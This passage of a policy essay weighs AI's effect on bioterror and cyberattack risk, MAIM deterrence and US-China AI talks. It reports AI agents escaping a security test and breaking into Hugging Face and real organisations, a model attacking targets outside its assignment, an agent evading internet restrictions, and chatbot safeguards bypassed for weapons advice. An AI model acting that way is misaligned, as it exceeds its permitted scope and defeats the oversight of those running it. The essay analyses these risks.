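In 2017 Rees bet Pinker $400 that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months. Those six months could begin at any time up to the end of 2020. The loser would pay a charity.

Covid-19 easily met the bet's numerical test. Between June and November 2020 alone, countries reported more than a million deaths from it. The dispute is over whether the pandemic began with an error. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it spread to people from animals at a market.

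Many of the earliest known COVID-19 cases were in people linked to a Wuhan market that sold live mammals, and many virologists consider this good evidence for a natural origin. Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for coronavirus research. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization reported in 2025 that most of the published evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data. That same year, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

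*This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's pandemic response, now thinks the pandemic most likely began with a laboratory leak. This is one informed person's judgement, although Turley welcomes it as a vindication of the theory. The missing Chinese records would be much better evidence.

The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it in 2021, after the deadline had passed. The science writer Matt Ridley later expected Rees to have to pay, although he thinks Rees was probably right. Apparently nobody has ruled on the bet since.

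Either result would be weaker evidence than the publicity suggests. If Rees won, it would show that an accident at a well-funded institute can kill millions. That is a reason to worry about the number of such institutes, but it is not evidence about terrorists. A win for Pinker would be weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because even if they happened once a decade on average, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of none in three and a half years.

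The uncertainty matters more for attribution. Six years after millions of people died, governments can't agree on whether anyone was to blame. Not everyone would welcome an answer. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Rees thinks that identifying a "villain" would worsen relations between the United States and China.

### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

Neither attack involved AI. The best evidence on whether AI could have helped is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. Their tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

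The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and did not teach them to use the equipment. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

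Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On the easiest of the three core tasks, growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

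Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI lowers the success rate. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85 per cent. People with AI also got further in the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

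These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The result surprised many experts. METR (2026), which published a co-author's reflections on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the AI, expecting 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to complete the core sequence.

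AI of the same generation helped far more with work on paper. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.5-fold. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Opus 4 was among the models available in both that study and the laboratory trial. Planning tests can therefore greatly overstate how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench.

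One explanation is tacit knowledge, and some of the novices' reports support it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this to be difficult. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

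### Bad advice and better models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute much of the trouble to bad advice. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory.

By the new count, only 29 of the 60 people who requested materials made choices that could have worked. The original analysis had recorded 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate in the physical part was about 41 per cent, not 21, and poor laboratory work explained fewer of the failures than the original analysis had suggested.

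With better advice, about 25 people might have completed the task instead of 12, if all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions.

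A trial that ended in August 2025 therefore can't show how much today's models would help. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many older tests have become uninformative, and that recent gains are mostly on hard tasks thought to be relevant to real danger. But a higher score may not mean more help for a novice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent on a virology test, while novices using AI scored 28 per cent. The novices missed much of what the models could offer. They could get more help as they become used to AI, even if the models don't improve.

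There is little later evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether Reflection's model, Beam, helped them more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people could already download. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage, and no developer or research group is known to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models.

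Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual rise in danger. If each of ten successive models is 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the danger rises to about 2.6 times its starting level, although none of the ten comparisons looks alarming.

A large benefit in the laboratory would not raise the overall risk in proportion, according to forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The forecast is only an opinion, but an attacker would still have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and spread the pathogen. The trial already conducted left out all of these steps, and Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building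 One is Still Hard* that its virus was simpler than influenza.

AI might not spread every biological ability widely. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, drug companies are training some of the strongest design tools on their own private data. If private data becomes the main source of progress, the most advanced tools could stay with rich companies.

### Restraints on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Even a perfect inspection system would check only governments, since the convention reaches private groups only through national laws.

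Companies that make DNA to order are a more practical checkpoint. Many compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. This can stop someone who has a sequence but can't make the DNA. However, screening has been voluntary for most of its history. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but an executive order sent it back for revision in 2025. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

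Voluntary screening of DNA orders protects less than its market share suggests. Even if companies with 80 per cent of sales screen their orders, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't. Screening software also has to keep up with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the typical human expert in a test of getting past screening. Software companies can improve their checks in response, but the improvements help only once DNA makers install them.

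AI companies add their own safeguards by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by blocking some answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts still obtained detailed advice about weapons when they tested several popular chatbots. One expert called the protections a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and did not enable real harm. The laboratory trial partly supports their reply, but only for models from mid-2025.

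SFist also reports that the Trump administration has cut some oversight and biodefence funding and left important posts unfilled. American oversight and biodefence have probably weakened just as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

It is plausible that small groups are gaining destructive power faster than institutions are gaining control in biology, but nobody has shown it. AI has clearly made knowledge easier to obtain. The only large laboratory trial is out of date, so we don't know whether AI has also made many more people able to carry out an attack. There is better evidence that the restraints are weak. If AI does give novices the practical skill, compulsory screening and inspections will not be in place everywhere to stop them.

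### Attacks on simulated networks

A program can copy itself, so individuals have long been able to damage far more computers than they could reach themselves. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread out of control and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the early internet. Breaking into a particular organisation takes a different skill, because the attacker has to complete a long series of steps, each of which depends on what they learned in the earlier ones.

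Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released over eighteen months. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

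Spending more on computing also improved results, by up to 59 per cent for a tenfold increase, and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Someone with money but little knowledge could therefore buy some of the performance that people used to need training to achieve.

Two months later the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts. In less than two years, models had gone from completing under two steps to completing the whole attack. No experiment in biology has measured practical ability growing nearly this fast.

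The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it. A company's security staff might notice an intruder partway through and stop the attack. But many hospitals, schools and small firms have no such staff, so the test may be fairly realistic for them.

AI can also attack targets that its operator never chose. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If later models behave like this outside a simulation, someone using one for a small crime could accidentally cause large-scale damage.

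Defenders have the same tools and sometimes get them earlier. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning implies that better tools on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. Nobody knows how far the world's software has moved from the first stage to the second, because measuring that would require counting undiscovered flaws.

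The power of small groups is growing most clearly in computing. The evidence that it is growing faster than defence is weaker, because the institute measured attacks but not how fast the defences of real networks were improving. The harm has also been far from catastrophic. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, was among the costliest cyberattacks ever and did about $10 billion of damage. That was about 0.01 per cent of one year's world GDP, far below Bostrom's threshold.

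### Four months to prepare

The most capable models usually run on their developers' computers, so a developer can refuse a request, close a suspicious account or withdraw the model. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity, reports that the American government had Anthropic's best model switched off for about three weeks in the summer of 2026. Nobody could switch off an open-weight model in this way, because thousands of people may already have copies. People can also retrain such a model to stop it from refusing requests.

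The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones (cited in *BioTIER*, 2026). Testers can find a dangerous ability in a closed model while somebody still controls access to it. That control ends once an open model has the same ability, so institutions have about four months between the first public warning and uncontrolled access.

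Suppose a protection takes *T* months to put in place after the warning and open models are *L* months behind. If *T* is longer than *L*, people are exposed for *T* − *L* months. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. If *L* is four months, that pace would leave people exposed for seven months, even if everyone could get a dose at once. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

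Governments can lengthen the lag or shorten the time they need to prepare. By this arithmetic, a month gained either way is equally useful. Starting before the warning is better still, because a city that has already installed good air filters doesn't need advance notice.

The four-month lag is an average for general ability. Open models could be further behind in biology if their developers left dangerous material out of the training data, or closer in programming, where many companies compete. Developers also test models privately before release, which gives anyone they warn some extra time. But a thief who stole a closed model would eliminate the lag. An attacker still needs powerful hardware to run the largest open models, although renting it is far easier than building a laboratory.

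The danger can also rise while the lag stays the same. If both kinds of model improve at the same speed, open models will stay four months behind, but the abilities that reach the public will be more powerful each year. Governments would have to do more preparation in the same four months.

### Rules for AI developers

Before 2023 hardly any law dealt specifically with the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU has postponed many of the Act's other duties, which cover high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 or August 2028. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

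These laws help officials learn about dangers early, which is useful when they have so little time. The laws mostly require assessment and disclosure, so a developer that accurately reports a dangerous ability has met much of its obligation, even if an open model with the same ability appears a few months later.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

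By then, companies had shown that they could not always control their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The same month, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models.

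OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the world's best AI engineers and strong commercial reasons to avoid such incidents. If they can't reliably contain an agent in a test they designed, a small firm running a similar agent probably can't either. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and the companies disclosed them and changed their procedures. But the incidents are direct evidence, of a kind no one has for biology, that control has fallen behind ability inside the institutions closest to the technology.

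The accord would do little about open-weight models even if all six companies kept their promises. Several of the strongest come from Chinese developers that did not sign the accord, such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3.

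## Whether rivalry over advanced AI can be stabilised by deterrence

Only two countries are close to the frontier of AI. In November 2026 President Trump called the United States and China the field's only leading players and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

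Among states, the rivalry is bipolar, which Waltz and Mearsheimer thought safer than rivalry among several major powers. But private companies build the leading American models, and once a model's trained parameters are leaked or released, thousands of people may have it. Governments therefore face a contest between two powers first, and soon afterwards the spread of the technology it produces.

### Disabling a rival's project

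*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that deterrence can manage the contest between states over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might find every enemy submarine or build a missile defence that worked, and so escape mutual assured destruction.

The quickest route would be what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If one system worked at 100 times human speed and its developer ran 10,000 copies, they would do roughly the work of a million researchers. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

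A rival government would have reason to fear such a project, because the developer could use the result to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it finishes, and they think a government that expects this will not attempt one. They call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, and believe it already exists.

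The proposed attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would begin by reading the developers' messages. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly sabotage a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A deterrent threat is supposed to change the incentive to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that incentive with a small model of the usual argument for racing. Two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both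 would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Suppose a country that races alone has a chance *s* of being sabotaged, which would leave it with 1 point. Its expected score is 4 − 3*s*, which is less than 3 once *s* is above one third. The points only rank the outcomes, so that threshold is not a forecast. But sabotage evidently doesn't have to be certain to make restraint worthwhile.

Although MAIM's name echoes MAD, it relies mostly on deterrence by denial rather than punishment. To carry out a MAIM threat, a government must attack first, because of what it thinks a project will become, whereas under MAD it has to carry out its threat only after someone has attacked it.

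The nearest nuclear precedents are therefore the attacks on unfinished weapons programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. They also recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so. Every preventive attack on a nuclear programme so far, in Iraq, Syria and Iran, has hit a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. MAIM would require nuclear powers to threaten each other with preventive attacks.

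### Seeing the danger in time

A threat works best when both sides know what will trigger it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a full recursion from research in which AI only assists people, but outsiders may be unable to tell a laboratory where people still approve every experiment from one where they have just stopped doing so.

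Governments that set the threshold early will be tempted to attack ordinary commercial research, but those that set it late may have little time to act. A government may also cross its rival's threshold without knowing it was there.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a country afraid of sabotage has good reason to let others inspect its projects and see that they are harmless. Human inspectors might see trade secrets, so AI systems could examine the code instead and report only whether a project was building a forbidden model. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative, and it would require each side to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

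The largest data centres are easy to find because satellites can photograph the buildings. Many companies' communications are also badly protected, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most of these companies. But satellite images can't show what the chips inside the buildings are doing, and a government that feared sabotage could divide a project among several ordinary-looking sites.

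Hiding a project would also become easier if researchers found ways to do the same work with fewer chips. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it would need about 3,000 after five years. The proposal relies on the most advanced work having to happen in a few enormous buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this may not last, which is one reason they want inspections.

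More rivals would make undetected cheating harder but would also cause more false alarms. According to the paper itself, a project can expect an attack if *any* rival finds it unacceptably dangerous. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the most frightened government decides for all of them whether to attack.

### Sabotage and escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues think a government could not protect its project from sabotage. Building a giant data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and a bunker would not protect against a disloyal employee. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty ended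 when the United States withdrew in 2002.

It is less clear that quiet sabotage would achieve enough. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they may lose little more than a week's work if they notice an attack within a week. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. If each successful attack sets a project back three months and the attacker needs six months to prepare another, the project moves forward half the time and a year's work takes two years. That delay could decide a close race or give negotiators time, but it would not stop a determined government.

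Missiles would do more damage than a cyberattack, but a threat to use them is harder to believe. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that it will suffer a disaster because of a rival's project, and counts that disaster as a loss of 100. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10. A missile strike would certainly end the project but carries a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, also counted as a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 20. A cyberattack that halves the danger and carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war has an expected loss of about 6. The rival can work out that the government should choose the cyberattack, and so has reason to doubt a threat to use missiles.

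With these invented numbers, the missile strike becomes the best choice only once the government puts the chance of disaster above 38 per cent. It would then be choosing its most dangerous option late in the project, when it had the least time to check its information.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to prevent such a crisis by having governments explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities. This would help, but some of the milder attacks depend on secrecy. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for a saboteur. But a developer may then blame a sabotaged run on faulty software and start again. An attack that the victim never recognises delays one project but does not deter the next. If the victim does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country.

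Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue against racing to build advanced AI, but they also raise a deeper problem for deterrence. They list preventive war as one of five ways advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. If governments believe that AGI will let its owner dominate the world, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. MAIM depends on the same belief, since nobody would risk attacking a nuclear power over a modest commercial advantage. As governments become more convinced that the winner takes everything, the threat of sabotage becomes more believable, but war also becomes more likely.

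They question whether the winner would take everything. They also object to treating a rival's decision to race as fixed, because a country that holds back may make its rival less afraid and so less likely to race. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. They prefer international cooperation, but think "carefully crafted" deterrence may have a place beside it.

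Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about cooperation by itself. They argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities a pause would forbid, and that without reliable checks each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They think countries will abandon a treaty that has no force behind it. But sabotage also requires good information, because a government that can't tell whether its rival is honouring a pause will struggle to know when to attack.

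MAIM is more convincing as pressure for inspections than as lasting deterrence. Two governments that can damage each other's data centres have some reason to be cautious and to talk, even if neither can completely stop the other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves present the stand-off as temporary.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
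| Cost of entry | Years of work by a state, and scarce fissile material | Vast data centres to build a leading model, far less to run a copy |
| Copying | Each new bomb needs more fissile material | Anyone who has the trained parameters can copy them like other files |
| Civilian value | Almost none for the bomb itself | The same model can write ordinary software and attack code |
| Attribution | A missile launch usually shows where it came from | A cyberattack or spoiled training run may not |
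| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Arsenals change over years | Leading models change within months |

The nuclear comparison works best for the early stages of production. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Few companies can make these chips, and inspectors can count the chips. The amount of computing used to build a model also has a correlation above 95 per cent with its performance on standard tests. So controlling chips is a plausible way to limit who can build the next leading model.

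Controlling chips does less to limit who can use a finished AI model than who can train one. Uranium has to be inside every bomb, but most of the chips that trained a model are free for other work once training ends, and a copy can run on far fewer. Chips also have many more legitimate buyers than highly enriched uranium. The trade is already hard to police. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to the US Senate that some of the company's chips were smuggled.

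AI's civilian value also makes inspection harder. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure the proportion of uranium-235, which is mostly below 5 per cent in power-reactor fuel and normally needs to be about 90 per cent for weapons. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI model that can help develop both drugs and poisons. A country that would lose little from a ban on weapons alone could lose a great deal from a ban on a technology used in most offices.

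Private ownership of AI projects complicates deterrence. During the Cold War, the governments that received threats also decided what their weapons laboratories would build. An AI company might begin recursive self-improvement without its government fully understanding what the company was doing. A foreign government would probably still treat the project as a national one and hold Washington or Beijing responsible. To prevent an attack, either government would need to know what its own companies were doing and be able to stop them.

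The superpowers also had more time to agree on limits. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the first treaties limiting the two arsenals came in 1972. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so an AI agreement that took 23 years to reach would cover technology that had long been obsolete.

### Two governments and thousands of users

Even if MAIM prevented any state from seeking dominance, it would do little about a sect running a copied model on rented computers, because there would be no large project to sabotage. It would also leave many dangerous models in place, since governments are supposed to tolerate ordinary commercial AI and attack only projects that could upset the balance of power. A model that could help a novice grow a virus might be far from superintelligence, so neither the United States nor China would have a reason to disable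 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues add nonproliferation to deterrence. They argue that deterrence influences what states intend, but terrorists and small outlaw states are less predictable, so governments must limit what these actors can do. They doubt that giving everyone the same tools would protect people well enough, because treatments take longer to develop than new pathogens, and power and water systems may run outdated software for decades.

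*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controls at three points. Governments would keep track of chips, developers would protect trained parameters from theft, and models that remained under their developers' control would refuse dangerous requests. A chip could use signal delays from several known places to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if someone had moved it illegally. It could also need a new electronic permit at regular intervals to keep working.

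Location checks would help against smugglers but wouldn't reveal what a lawful customer was doing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so all three controls work best before release, when a few companies still hold the parameters.

The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons because both already had them and the controls were aimed mainly at others. American chip controls, by contrast, are aimed at China as well as at terrorists. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues' example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China. Beijing has an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists,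 but not through a chip-tracking system that also keeps China behind.

### A hotline without limits

The two governments nevertheless held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology SI or AI.

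On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

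Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, mentioned an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo pointed out that before the two governments could warn each other, they would have to make their own companies report such incidents.

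Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

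In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, which makes it harder to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this version would work in practice.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

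Some developers want more than talks. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate their pace, and seeking cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

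Wang, one of the originators of MAIM, published a warning on 22 November. VOA quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Sabotage by a rival, as MAIM envisages, is of little help if the developer's own system is the danger and the rival notices too late.

These calls for a slowdown come from people who would gain if their competitors slowed down, although they would have to slow down too. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and might not delay the technology much. That is a reason to coordinate, and to judge the proposals by whether outsiders can check compliance. The evaluators are therefore the most useful part of Amodei's plan so far, because they could show whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

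The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September now has deadlines. Sputnik quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the end of December 2026 they are to hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls, including ones to stop models entering computer systems without permission. The companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI, but auditors might find the incidents that Washington would need to report to Beijing.

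These arrangements resemble the early, modest steps in Cold War arms control. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war. The AI incident channel has much the same purpose, though a serious AI incident is far harder to define than a possible nuclear explosion.

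A pause among AI developers would be closer to the informal halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. Large tests were hard to hide, so each country could see whether the others were complying. The halt still lasted less than three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. An AI pause would have the same problem with developers who did not join, and a training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

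No agreement on AI so far resembles the 1972 treaties, which limited missiles and missile defences and relied on satellites to check compliance. By the time those talks began, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, so a ceiling didn't lock in a large American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a council panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A limit agreed now would require China to accept second place, unless the terms let China catch up, in which case the United States would have to give up its lead.

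## Whether stronger control removes the danger or moves it

The agreements governments and companies have reached so far restrain dangerous technology only lightly. Much stronger control might prevent more disasters, but it would also give whoever held it great power over everyone else. If that power could itself cause a catastrophe, closing the gap between individual power and institutional restraint might only replace one danger with another.

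### What policing and world governance would have to do

Bostrom considers four ways for civilisation to survive a very destructive invention. Civilisation could stop developing technology, change what people want, police individuals almost perfectly, or gain a way to settle the most serious disputes between states. He thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Changing the motives of nearly everyone on Earth looks no easier, which leaves preventive policing and global governance.

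Preventive policing suits the danger from individuals. It would mean watching people closely enough to stop anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment could deter. The danger from states is better suited to global governance, which would mean getting them to cooperate even when their vital security interests tempted them to cheat.

| Type of vulnerability | Example | Preventive policing | Global governance |
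|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | The main remedy | Needed if some states won't police their citizens |
| Type-2a: powerful actors have reasons to cause mass destruction | A safe nuclear first strike | Little help, and possibly harmful | The main remedy |
| Type-2b: many people each do slight harm that adds up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than ours | Usually unnecessary, since states can penalise polluters later | The main remedy |
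| Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little help | Helps only if somebody suspects the danger |

Policing can make conflict between states worse because a government that controls its people well can also fight better. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

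Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single unpoliced country would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is well governed and refuses surveillance to uphold its citizens' constitutional right to privacy. Other countries would have grounds to demand that it change.

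The Baruch Plan of 1946 came closest to a real attempt at such governance. The United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed, even though the conditions for agreement were about as good as they have ever been. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and people had just seen what they could do.

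### A camera around every neck

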